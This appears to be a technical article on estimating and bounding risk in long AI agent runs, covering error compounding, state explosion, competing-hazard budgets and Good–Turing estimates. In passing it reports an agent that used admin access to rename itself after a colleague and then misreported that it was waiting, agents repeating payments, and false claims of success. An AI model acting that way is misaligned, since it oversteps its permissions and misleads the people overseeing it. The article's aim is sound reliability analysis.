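# Error compounding and growing state spaces in long AI agent runs: how to estimate and bound the risk

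## Why small error rates matter in long agent runs

Error compounding occurs when a small chance of error at each step of a long process adds up to a large chance of at least one error. Engineers have long dealt with it in machines and power stations. It now matters for AI agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM) works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the surrounding software that calls tools, keeps track of state and schedules checks. An agent may act hundreds or thousands of times before a person looks at the outcome.

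Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a return train journey and a hotel for under €400. The agent searches a timetable, opens a fare page, compares two hotels, fills in a form, pays, and enters the dates in the traveller's calendar. A step is a unit of the agent's activity that the analyst chooses in advance. Here each tool call is a step, though a model turn would work as well. The trajectory is the full sequence of actions and the observations that came back. The horizon is either the number of steps the task requires or the number a run takes, and these can differ greatly. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a run is sometimes long because errors have already happened.

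### The baseline formula

Let ε be the probability that a step goes wrong. The step then goes right with probability 1 − ε. If the steps are independent, two in a row go right with probability (1 − ε)², and a run of T steps contains no error with probability

S(T) = (1 − ε)^T

S(T), the survival probability, is the probability that no error has happened by step T. When ε is small, S(T) is close to e^(−εT), so making a run ten times longer lowers S(T) about as much as making each step ten times more error-prone.

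| Error rate per step | No error in 10 steps | No error in 100 steps | No error in 1,000 steps | First step count with a chance below one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 6,932 |
| 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 69,315 |

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right is dependable over ten steps, but by step 69 it has more likely than not made a mistake. By the same formula, for a target survival probability S over T steps, the error rate per step, ε, must be no more than 1 − S^(1/T). A 99% chance of an error-free run over 1,000 steps therefore requires an ε of no more than about 1 in 100,000.

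Nothing obliges the error rate to stay the same from the first step to the last. The general form replaces ε with a hazard, λ_t, the probability that the event first happens at step t given that it has not happened before:

S(T) = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_T)

This follows from the chain rule of probability and holds whatever the agent does, because each factor is already conditional on the earlier steps. The difficulty is in estimating the hazards. If an analyst measures a hazard of 0.1% per step over the first 100 steps and assumes it stays constant through step 1,000, the forecast is a 37% chance of survival. But if the hazard rises to 0.3% after step 100, perhaps because the agent has begun to lose track of earlier instructions, the true chance is 6%. Wang and colleagues add that λ_t is an average over all the histories that survive to step t, and that the hazard on any one path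 may depend on the task, what has happened so far and the controls in force.

### What the baseline leaves out

Besides equal rates, the baseline takes for granted that steps are independent and that no error is ever put right. Agents break both assumptions.

Errors cluster. In the software-engineering runs that *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines, the next step is wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer-use runs, where the agent operates a graphical interface, the figures are 5.3% and 58.1%. If the software figures held exactly at every step, and the first step had a 3% chance of being wrong, about 4.8% of steps in a long run would be wrong. Treating errors as independent at that average rate would give a fifty-step run a 9% chance of containing no error. The true chance would be 0.97^50,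 or 22%, because the error rate stays at 3% until the first error. The average therefore overstates the risk of a first error and greatly understates the risk in the steps just after one.

At the level of whole tasks the baseline misses in both directions. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B, an open-weight model, passed 75.8% of short tasks; for tasks about four times as long the baseline predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, and the model passed 22.2%. The paper takes this as a sign that a model which has made a wrong call tends to persist in it. Qwen3 30B may be one of the worse cases, though. Over the ten models tested the average pass rate was 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, and the fourth power of 76.3% is only about 34%. (Averaging over unlike models flatters the long-task figure somewhat, so this comparison is rough.)

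*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents work through chains of dependent calls to software services, found a gap in the other direction, with chains succeeding more often than step success rates predict. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when tested on them individually, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for a chain of twenty, but it passed 72.7%. Some of that gap comes from the grading. A chain is graded on its final answer, its final state and the earlier checks that later segments depend on, so a mistake in the middle that affects none of these doesn't count. The paper attributes the rest to real competence. Either way, the product of step success rates is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the chance of completing the task.

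Recovery is a large part of the reason. An agent that types the wrong date into the booking form can notice the mistake on the next page and go back. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, in which GPT-4's file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Their own study examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of these runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the study included only failed runs, it doesn't show how often agents in general catch their mistakes, and a language model did the annotation. The results do suggest that agents often miss chances to recover.

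### Failing the task and causing harm

A risk estimate has to separate task failure from harm, though "error" has so far covered both. A run fails its task if it ends without delivering what the user asked for. It causes harm if it has an effect that someone had good reason to prevent, whether or not it completes the task. For example, the travel agent might book the right train at the right price but pay for it twice, or send a passport number to the wrong hotel. The traveller would still arrive on time, and a test that checks only the booking would mark the run as a success.

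Duplicate actions of this kind are fairly common in tests. Wang and colleagues cite LIMBO, a 2026 benchmark in which frontier models, in 56–74% of episodes, repeated a write operation that was still in progress or that the system had delivered twice. In UndoBench, another 2026 benchmark, simple retries after a lost acknowledgement duplicated external effects in 53% of trials. Both benchmarks are designed to provoke the fault, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

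The same arithmetic applies to task failure and to harm, with a different event in the hazard. It fits harm better because it assumes no recovery. An agent can correct a failed edit, but, as Wang and colleagues put it, "a sent message stays sent", so for an irreversible harm the first occurrence is the one that counts. Preventing harm can also conflict with completing tasks. An agent that stops and asks before every payment will cause fewer double charges and finish fewer bookings.

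Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with the task undone and the account still under the wrong name. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside the agent, but a step count alone would give each of them the same weight as a turn spent waiting.

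### Probabilistic risk assessment and the scenarios nobody lists

Engineers estimate the risk of such chains of events with probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear industry took up in the 1970s. An analyst lists the ways an accident could unfold, estimates the probability of each event given the ones before it, multiplies the probabilities along each path, and adds up the paths that end in the same harm. For the double payment, suppose the payment page times out in 2% of runs, the agent then pays again in 60% of those, and the seller misses the duplicate half the time. That path leads to an uncaught double payment in 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.6%, of runs. The steps need not be independent, because each probability is conditional on the path so far.

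The total covers only the listed paths, so a scenario that nobody thought of counts as zero. One agent renamed itself after a person it could not find, which few analysts would have listed in advance. The uncertainty from such omissions is called completeness uncertainty, and nuclear regulators treat it separately from uncertainty about the model's numbers or form. More test runs will make the 2% estimate in the example more precise, but they help with a missing path only if a run happens to take it, and the number of possible trajectories grows with every step.

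### How long agents now work

The best-known measure of how long a task an AI system can handle is the time horizon, which is based on human working time rather than the number of steps an agent takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the duration at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can run alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects that common misreading and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks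 they complete.

Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, at around 110 minutes. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, on a larger set of tasks, and warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". METR (2026) had already written in January that the suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In METR's next major update, on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take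 people far longer, and finds models weaker where the work calls for judgement. The 16 hours is best read as a rough lower bound as of May. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Agents do less well on everyday work at OpenAI. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of its staff's research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that take four to eight hours. A risk estimate needs a success rate far above 50%, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

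Converting hours to steps requires knowing an agent's pace. The agent that renamed itself took 98 actions in 22 minutes. At that pace, an eight-hour run would take more than 2,000 steps. Eight hours is the longest budget in RE-Bench, one of the task sets METR draws on. At one error per thousand steps, the baseline gives such a run about a 12% chance of containing no errors. It does not measure whether the errors would matter.

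An analyst could improve on the baseline with a Markov model, which sorts the situations a run can be in into a limited number of states and assumes that the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Some states, such as completion or a harmful effect, are absorbing, meaning that the analysis ends when the run enters one. It is unsettled whether any such method predicts well over long runs. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists "whether long-horizon reliability admits any general predictive theory at all" among the field's open problems. A bound is less demanding than a prediction, because it only has to be a figure that the true probability does not exceed. The question is whether step rates or Markov models can supply a bound that still holds when a run is longer than the tests or takes a path that nobody listed.

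## Counting the possible trajectories and grouping them into states

If an agent can choose among b actions at each step, it can follow b^T different sequences in T steps. With ten tools and twenty steps, there are 10^20 possible sequences. A computer checking a million of them per second would need about three million years to check them all.

That figure is too low because it counts each tool call as a single choice. If each tool has five plausible argument settings, b rises to 50 and the count to about 10^34. A trajectory also includes the observations, so if each call can return a result, an error or a timeout, there are about 3 × 10^43 possible trajectories. Many agents also send several calls at once. Four calls can finish in 24 different orders, so five such batches multiply the total by 24^5, or about 8 million.

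The 10^20 possible sequences are too many to check one by one, and a thousand test runs can follow at most a thousand of them. The count doesn't measure risk, though. Most of the sequences make no sense, such as twenty calendar entries in a row, and have almost no chance of happening.

### Why there can be far fewer states

A state is a summary of where a run stands, and many trajectories can lead to the same state. If the analyst ignores the order of the twenty calls and records only how often the agent used each tool, the 10^20 sequences fall into 10,015,005 groups. Recording only which tools the agent used leaves 1,023 groups. For the travel agent, four facts might be enough: whether it has booked the train, whether it has booked the hotel, whether it has sent zero, one, or more payments, and whether it has filled in the calendar. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 states, however long the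 run is.

Adding facts to each state soon undoes the saving from grouping, because the number of states is the product of the number of values each fact can take. Thirty yes-or-no facts make more than a billion states. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted 1,533 short recordings from wearable sensors by the wearer's activity, then also by the tilt of the sensor, then also by the intensity of the movement. The number of states in the data rose from 14 to 44 to 78, leaving fewer recordings per state on average.

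Keeping too few facts is also a problem, because it hides differences in risk between runs. In the double-payment example, an analyst with a single state for "has sent a payment" would find that 1.2% of runs go on to pay twice. But the risk is 60% for the 2% of runs that met a timeout and close to zero for the rest. If the seller's server slows down and 10% of payments time out, the average rises to 6% although the agent hasn't changed. For a risk estimate, a good state groups runs that all have about the same chance of ending badly.

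Grouping an LLM agent's trajectories into states is hard to do exactly, because the model chooses each action from its whole context, the text it has received and written so far. Strictly speaking, the state is that context. It grows with every step, so a run never returns to an earlier state, and two runs share a state only if their text so far is identical. Grouping therefore doesn't reduce the number of cases to count, because there are as many states as trajectories. A harness that periodically replaces the context with a summary shortens the text, but two summaries are rarely identical either.

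Even a much smaller state may rarely recur. Song (2025), in *Where to Search*, logged 34,651 moves by an LLM-based system that searched for a formula to fit a dataset. Each move went from one formula to another, so the system could return to an earlier formula. After Song removed moves that were rare for their starting formula, only about 2% of the formulas in the resulting graph lay on a loop. The share is larger with a weaker filter, so the 2% describes the system's habitual moves.

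*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) tested how much history an agent needs to carry forward. In two text-based environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the researchers searched for small programs that update a compact state after each step. Agents working from that state often did as well as a reference agent and read far fewer tokens, though the reduction varied a lot between families of tasks. Much of the context can therefore be irrelevant to success. However, two runs in the same compact state may still differ in how likely they are to do harm, which success rates don't measure.

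### State explosion and its remedies

Computer scientists call this growth state explosion. They have dealt with it for decades in model checking, which builds a model of every state a system can reach and checks whether any violates a stated property, such as "the agent never pays twice".

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies the method to LLMs that play small games. In one game, the player crosses a frozen lake of sixteen squares, some of them holes, and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The paper's tool asks the LLM for a move only in states that the LLM's earlier moves can lead to. It then passes the resulting model to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which computes the exact chance of an event such as falling into a hole. An agent on a live booking website meets none of the method's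 three requirements: a complete written model of the environment, fixed random seeds so that the LLM always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and an LLM that sees only the current state.

The standard remedies for state explosion each carry over to agents in part. Abstraction merges states that differ only in details irrelevant to the property being checked. To check for double payments, an analyst can drop the hotel's name and keep the number of payments and whether a confirmation arrived. The merged state has to allow every move that any of its members allows, so if the checker finds no route to a double payment, there is none in the detailed model either. However, the merged model may contain routes that no real run could take, which can cause false alarms.

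With partial-order reduction, the checker explores only one order of actions that don't affect each other. Ten independent lookups can happen in about 3.6 million orders, but if the website only answers queries, the checker needs to explore just one. Two payments against the same €400 limit do affect each other, because the first can make the second fail. Lookups that are independent for the website may still not be independent for an LLM agent, because results enter its context in the order they arrive, and it may act differently on the same results in a different order.

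Symbolic methods describe a whole set of states with one formula. For example, "the total spent is at most €400 and no payment is pending" covers 40,001 possible totals, counted in cents, and a solver can work out what the payment code does to all of them together. This works well for ordinary code, but nobody has a comparable formula for an LLM's choices. An analyst would therefore assume the model can do anything the harness permits and check only the harness. Caps that must hold for every history rely on the same assumption.

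A bounded search explores every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are about 1.1 million sequences of up to six steps, which a computer can handle, and about 1.1 trillion of up to twelve. Finding no failure within six steps does not rule out one at the seventh. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines bounded search with LLM agents. The agents infer what a piece of software is supposed to do and plan the checks, and a bounded model checker runs them. The system found confirmed defects in heavily tested libraries, but it checks program code, not the behaviour of the agents themselves.

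*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no approach to verifying agents' plans that is at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the requirements and compatible with useful work. Even a checker that searches every state can miss a harm if it is given the wrong property to check, which happens often. On one benchmark, LLMs that translated requirements into a formal planning language got the meaning right in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases.

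### Dynamic event trees and the branches they drop

Nuclear engineers ran into the same growth in the number of paths in probabilistic risk assessment, where they draw the possible paths of an accident as an event tree. The probabilities of the branches at each node sum to 1 (*ETMA*, 2020). In a traditional tree, the analyst draws the branches and fixes their order by hand. In a dynamic event tree, a simulator does this by running a model of the plant until something could go more than one way, such as a valve that may open or stick. It then saves the plant's state and runs each possibility from there.

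Sandia National Laboratories' *Dynamic Event Tree Branching* explains that in the lab's ADAPT tool, the simulated condition of the plant triggers each branch, so branches appear only where they make physical sense. Li, Mosleh and colleagues built a similar tool around MELCOR, a program that simulates severe reactor accidents. An analyst could do the same for an agent by saving a copy of its test environment at the payment page and continuing from that copy once for each way the page might respond.

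According to *Conditional Tree Reduction in the ADAPT Framework*, a dynamic tree may be orders of magnitude larger than a traditional one for the same initial event. Sandia National Laboratories' *ADAPT* gives a range from hundreds of branches to over a million. Programs therefore stop following a branch once its probability falls below a cut-off. *Simulation Based Probabilistic Risk Assessment (SIMPRA)* (2021) describes a scheduler that does this and adds up the probabilities of the dropped branches. If that sum isn't small, the final estimate may be badly wrong. Conventional models also use cut-offs routinely. According to *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (2020), RiskSpectrum, which is licensed at more than 60% of the world's nuclear power plants, relies on a cut-off to handle models with tens of thousands of basic events, and its users have to keep the effect within acceptable bounds.

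A small example shows how much the cut-off can leave out. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, and each step has six possible outcomes: the expected one, with probability 95%, and five unusual ones, with probability 1% each. There are then 6^20, or about 3.7 × 10^15, possible paths.

| Cut-off | Paths followed to the end | Total probability of the dropped branches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 64.2% |
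| 1 in 1,000 | 101 | 26.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,851 | 7.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 147,351 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,175,476 | 0.3% |

With a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, no dropped branch has a probability above 1 in 10,000, yet together the dropped branches account for more than a quarter of the total probability. This dropped probability may not be spread evenly over good and bad outcomes. If a double payment requires two unusual events, a timeout and then a retry without checking, every path that leads to one is dropped, and the risk calculated from the remaining tree is zero. An upper bound on the risk has to add all the dropped probability to the probability of harm in the remaining tree, which here gives 26.4%. Longer runs lose even more: over 100 steps with the same cut-off, only the path on which nothing unusual happens is kept, and its probability is 0.6%.

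### When new states stop appearing

Listing the states may be possible if an analyst can group trajectories into states that recur. *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of this recurrence. Vatsa and Eiers propose working out the best move in each state in advance, letting a simple program make those moves, and calling the LLM only for the rest. This combination, which they call a Bellman language model, helps only if the same states keep coming back.

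They tested this on the telecom part of τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer whose phone has one or more faults. They replayed 1,721 conversations containing 29,264 agent turns. The 22,538 text turns included 18,254 distinct messages, and 99 of the last 100 conversations contained a new one. The record of which checks the agent had made took 2,664 values, with new ones in 59 of the last 100 conversations. But the decision state, which consists of the kind of problem, whether it is fixed, anything that prevents a fix, and the next check due in a fixed order, took only 69 values. None of the last 179 conversations added a new one.

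If n independent conversations in a row bring nothing new, then with 95% confidence the share p of future conversations that bring something new is below about 3/n, because (1 − p)^n falls to 5% at that value. For n = 179, the bound is 1.7%. On the test tasks, only 2 of 965 conversations (0.2%) brought something new. But the number of conversations after the last new one depends partly on luck. When Vatsa and Eiers shuffled the conversations 200 times, it ranged from 18 to 677 in 95% of the shuffles, which would have put the bound between 0.4% and 17%.

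Their most important caveat is that changing the agent's setup can lead it to unseen decision states. The 965 test conversations came from Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 5.5 working on their own, as most of the training conversations did. When the researchers gave Qwen a written checklist and turned on its thinking mode, it reached an unseen decision state in 24 of 114 conversations (21%). Neither model had done so on the same 114 tasks without the checklist. The customers were also LLMs, and real ones may vary more.

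A small set of states can still leave out information relevant to risk. Among the 965 test conversations, 281 were on tasks with a type of fault that never occurred in the training data, yet only one of these reached a new decision state, because the state has no field for the fault. The controller doesn't need one, since it works through a list of checks and eventually reaches the new fault. But an analyst would be wrong to conclude from the lack of new states that nothing new is happening.

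Vatsa and Eiers bound how much the controller can lose by grouping conversations into states. Let ε be the largest difference, between two conversations in the same state, in the expected cost of finishing the task after a given move. Deciding from the grouped states adds at most 2ε to the expected cost per decision. If ε is a tenth of a customer turn and a conversation has 15 decisions, the loss is at most three turns. The bound applies to a program that chooses its moves from the state. An unaided LLM chooses from the full conversation, so the bound doesn't limit how differently it may behave in two conversations that share a state.

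Outside narrow workflows, there may be little to group into states. In the same paper, a coding agent worked on issues in SymPy, a mathematics library, and the controller's state determined the content of only 15–22% of the agent's turns, while most of the rest were spent writing code.

### Estimating the chance of something new

The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next observation will be a state not yet seen. The estimate is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of states seen exactly once and n is the number of observations. If any given observation had come last, its state would have been new only if it appeared nowhere else in the sample. This is true of f₁ of the n observations, so f₁/n estimates how often the next observation will be new.

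*Forking* (2026) gives the exact form. A state with probability p appears exactly once in n + 1 independent observations with probability (n + 1)p(1 − p)^n. Dividing by n + 1 leaves p(1 − p)^n, the probability that the state is absent from the first n observations and appears in the next. Summing this over all states gives the expected probability that the next observation is a new state.

Suppose an analyst logs 1,000 independent runs of the travel agent and labels each with the sequence of states it passed through. If 12 sequences occur exactly once, the estimated chance that the next run follows a sequence not in the log is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

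The guarantee behind that figure is much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a theorem by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n) of the true value. For 1,000 runs and 95% confidence the margin is 16 percentage points, so the analyst can guarantee only that the chance is below about 17%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 257,000 runs. In practice the estimate is usually closer than this margin. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) tested it on two artificial distributions with 100 categories each and found that it tracked the true value closely. But the typical error is not a worst-case bound for an unknown distribution.

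The estimate requires independent observations, but the steps within a run aren't independent. A rare state that lasts for four steps appears four times in the log, so it doesn't count as seen once, and the estimate comes out too low. Counting by run instead of by step fixes this. The number of states that occur in exactly one run, divided by the number of runs, estimates the expected number of new states in the next run. The chance of meeting at least one new state is at most that expected number.

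The answer also depends on what counts as the same state. The telecom conversations contain 18,254 distinct messages in 22,538 text turns. Each repeated message uses at least two turns, so at least 13,970 messages occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next message is new is therefore at least 62%. For the 69 decision states in the same conversations, the estimate is at most 69/29,264, or 0.24%. Both figures are rough because they treat turns as independent. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes the same effect on a smaller scale, where counting paraphrases as separate items inflates the estimate. Pal and colleagues use a stricter standard and ask how much probability lies in states seen fewer than five times. This share was about 95% for finely divided sensor data and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. Merging states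 can only lower the share, so a low figure may reflect coarse states rather than good coverage.

Good–Turing fails when the agent, its tools or its environment change, because f₁ and n describe the process that produced the old log. If the travel company adds a refund tool and the agent calls it in 30% of runs, at least 30% of runs will enter a state that no one has observed, but the estimate from the old log will still be 1.2%. The Qwen agent with the checklist is a real example. Vatsa and Eiers restart their count of conversations when the mix of tasks changes. The same precaution is needed after a new model version or a website redesign, and when an attacker is looking for situations the tests missed.

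### When to enumerate

Enumeration is worthwhile when an analyst can write down every possibility. An analyst can do this for the harness's code, the permission rules, a scripted workflow with a short list of moves, and perhaps the few steps around an irreversible action. If the payment code accepts only one payment per booking, a check of that code covers all 10^20 sequences, because the same rule applies on every path.

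Analysts can bound the probability of a harm without listing the possible trajectories. If 1,000 independent runs contain no double payment, the chance of one per run is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This holds whether the agent could have taken 10^20 paths or 10^43, because the bound depends on the number of runs. The method requires test runs that resemble future runs and a reliable way to detect the harm. Showing with the same confidence that a harm occurs in fewer than one run in a million takes about three million runs without it.

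States become useful again there, because they split a rare path into more common pieces, and the analyst can estimate the probability of each move between states separately. But the bound must then include the chance of leaving the known states. The chance of harm is at most the chance of harm within those states plus the chance of leaving them. In the travel example, even if an analyst could show that the known sequences lead to harm in only 0.1% of runs, the guaranteed bound would still be above 17%, almost all of it from sequences nobody has seen. A bad choice of states adds an error that neither term captures. For example, the agent that renamed itself after a colleague spent most of its run waiting for a reply. If the states didn't record account names, it would have been grouped with other waiting agents whose runs had gone normally.

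## Choosing the step, the end events and what to log

A failure rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, which is the number of chances the event had to happen. The analyst has to decide what counts as an event and as a chance before the test runs start, because nobody can recover data the harness didn't record.

### Units of exposure

Wang and colleagues count 201 events in the log of the agent that renamed itself. The agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes and changed outside systems twice, and both changes were mistakes. That is one mistake per 49 actions, per 11 minutes or per 100 or so logged events, but an error rate of 100% for external changes. One run can't establish a rate, but this one shows that an error rate of 2% means little unless we know what it is a percentage of.

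| Unit of exposure | What counts as one unit | What can change the rate although the agent is no more or less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | One request to a tool | Packing several operations into one script |
| Turn | One response from the model, with any tool calls in it | Sending several calls at once |
| Token | One word fragment that the model reads or writes | Counting text that the model reads again at each turn |
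| Clock time | One minute | A faster model or a slower server |
| Human time | One minute that a skilled person would need for the task | Timing different people |
| External change | One change to a system outside the agent | Drawing the boundary of "outside" elsewhere |

Even turns can be counted in different ways. In the documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, Anthropic describes a run that repairs a failing test in four turns. Three of them contain a total of five tool calls, and the fourth is the closing message. One error in that run would give an error rate of 20% per tool call, 25% per turn, or 33% per turn with a tool call. An analyst who counted messages, including the user's request and each tool result, would count ten. Anthropic tells users who cap the number of turns to allow one extra for the closing message, but another copy of the same page describes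 the cap as counting only turns with tool calls. A cap of three would therefore cut off the closing message under the first description and allow it under the second.

Tokens are a convenient unit because providers charge for them, but a total usually includes the context the model rereads at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the context, ten turns process 55,000 tokens and a hundred turns process about five million. An agent that makes errors at a constant rate per turn would then seem to make about a ninth as many errors per token in the longer run. Counting only the tokens the model writes avoids this. *Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, Inspect, describes both counts. It also distinguishes clock time from working time, which excludes time spent waiting for a busy provider or a person's approval.

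Measuring errors per tool call instead of per turn can reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose agent A makes one tool call per turn and gets 1% of its calls wrong, while agent B makes four calls per turn and gets 0.5% of them wrong. Per turn, A looks safer, with a 1% chance of an error against 2% for B. But if both need 40 calls to finish a task, A has a 33% chance of making at least one error and B has an 18% chance.

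For most agents, the tool call is a sensible step because it is where the agent acts, and the harness can record or refuse it. The closing message should also count as a step, because the agent may falsely claim success in it. For the rate of a particular harm, a better denominator is the number of chances to cause it, such as the number of payments the agent sends. If the log also records the turn, tokens and time, the analyst can recount in another unit, which is safer than converting a rate with an average.

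### Required and realized horizon

Estimating risk from the number of steps a task needs (its required horizon) can give a much lower figure than estimating it from the number of steps a run takes (its realized horizon). If each step has a 0.1% chance of a harmful effect, the risk is 2.0% over twenty required steps and 7.7% if failed attempts lengthen the run to eighty. A forecast therefore needs the distribution of realized horizons, which nobody knows until the agent has run.

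When the realized horizon is the denominator, an agent can lower its error rate by wasting steps. The agent that renamed itself made both of its mistakes within roughly its first 17 actions, before it began waiting. Its error rate over those actions was about 12%, and the waiting brought it down to 2%. Human time, by contrast, is the same whether a run takes twenty steps or eighty, so a rate based on it doesn't reflect the longer run's additional chances to cause harm.

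Waiting steps dilute the rate less if the analyst stops counting exposure once the harm has happened, which requires defining the events that end a run.

### How a run can end

A run that completes its task can't later cause harm on that task, and a run that has already caused an irreversible harm can't go back to being harmless. Such events are competing events, because each one prevents the others from happening first. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, applies them to agents. At each step, which Bouke calls an attempt, one of four things happens:

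- The agent completes the task within its authorization.
- The agent stops safely, by declaring the task infeasible or handing it to a person, and takes no further action.
- An action has an out-of-scope effect, meaning that it changes something outside what the operator approved.
- The run continues.

The first three are absorbing states. If a monitor can halt the run, a halt is a fourth. Endings that fit none of these, such as an unverified claim of success that the test accepts, get a separate code.

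Let s_t, g_t and e_t be the probabilities of completion, a safe stop and an out-of-scope effect at step t, given that the run is still going. Their sum, h_t, is the probability that the run ends at that step. The cumulative incidence of out-of-scope effects, F(K), is the probability that one has ended the run by step K:

F(K) = e₁ + (1 − h₁) × e₂ + (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × e₃ + … (K terms)

Each term is the chance that the run reaches a step, multiplied by the chance that the effect happens there. If the rates are the same at every step, the terms form a geometric series and add up to

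F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

As K grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1, so the risk with no budget limit is e/h. For example, if each step has a 0.1% chance of an out-of-scope effect, a 2% chance of completion and a 0.5% chance of a safe stop, then h is 2.6% and the risk with no budget limit is 0.1/2.6, or about 3.8%.

The baseline formula, which ignores the other endings, would give this agent a 63% chance of an out-of-scope effect over 1,000 steps. That is the risk for an agent that takes up a new task whenever it finishes one, while the risk for a single task is 3.8%. At these rates a run lasts about 38 steps on average, so 1,000 steps is about 26 runs, and 26 runs at 3.8% each give a chance of about 64%.

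The ratio of completions to out-of-scope effects is not enough to determine the risk. In Bouke's example, two agents have a budget of ten steps and never stop safely. At each step, one has a 1% chance of completion and a 1% chance of an out-of-scope effect, and for the other both chances are 10%. The ratio is the same, so both agents would have a 50% risk with no step limit. Within ten steps, the formula gives 9.1% for the slower agent (Bouke prints 0.092) and 44.6% for the faster one, because far more of the faster agent's runs have ended by then. A report of the ratio should therefore include the budget or the total rate h.

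### The largest budget for a given risk

The formula can also run backwards. If the operator will accept a risk of ε at most, here a tolerance and not an error rate, solving F(K) ≤ ε for K gives

K_max = ln(1 − ε × h/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

For the agent above and a tolerance of 1%, ε × h/e is 0.01 × 0.026/0.001 = 0.26. The formula then gives ln(0.74)/ln(0.974) = −0.3011/−0.0263 ≈ 11.4, so the largest budget is 11 steps. The risk is 0.97% at 11 steps and 1.04% at 12. If the tolerance is at least e/h, here 3.8%, the risk stays within it at any budget and the formula isn't needed.

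Multiplying 0.1% by the number of steps would allow ten steps, one fewer than the formula that models the other endings. The gap is much larger at higher tolerances. At a 3% tolerance, multiplication allows 30 steps and the formula allows 57.

Bouke describes the result as conditional on the model and "not a guarantee". If the chance of an out-of-scope effect is 0.1% per step for the first five steps and 0.3% per step after that, adding up the terms one by one gives 0.99% at step 7 and 1.24% at step 8, so the largest budget is seven steps instead of eleven. The rates may also depend on the budget. An agent that knows it has two steps left may take a shortcut it would have avoided with twenty. Rates measured under one budget therefore may not hold under another, particularly if the harness shows the agent how many steps are left.

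### Why safe stopping lowers the risk

Raising the safe-stop rate lowers the risk even if e stays the same, because a stopped run takes no further steps that could cause harm. In the formula, a higher g raises h and so lowers e/h. The table keeps the out-of-scope rate at 0.1% and the completion rate at 2%.

| Safe-stop rate per step | Risk by step 11 | Risk with no budget limit | Runs completed with no limit | Largest budget for a 1% risk |
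|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99% | 4.8% | 95% | 11 |
| 0.5% | 0.97% | 3.8% | 77% | 11 |
| 3% | 0.86% | 2.0% | 39% | 13 |
| 7.9% | 0.69% | 1.0% | 20% | No limit needed |

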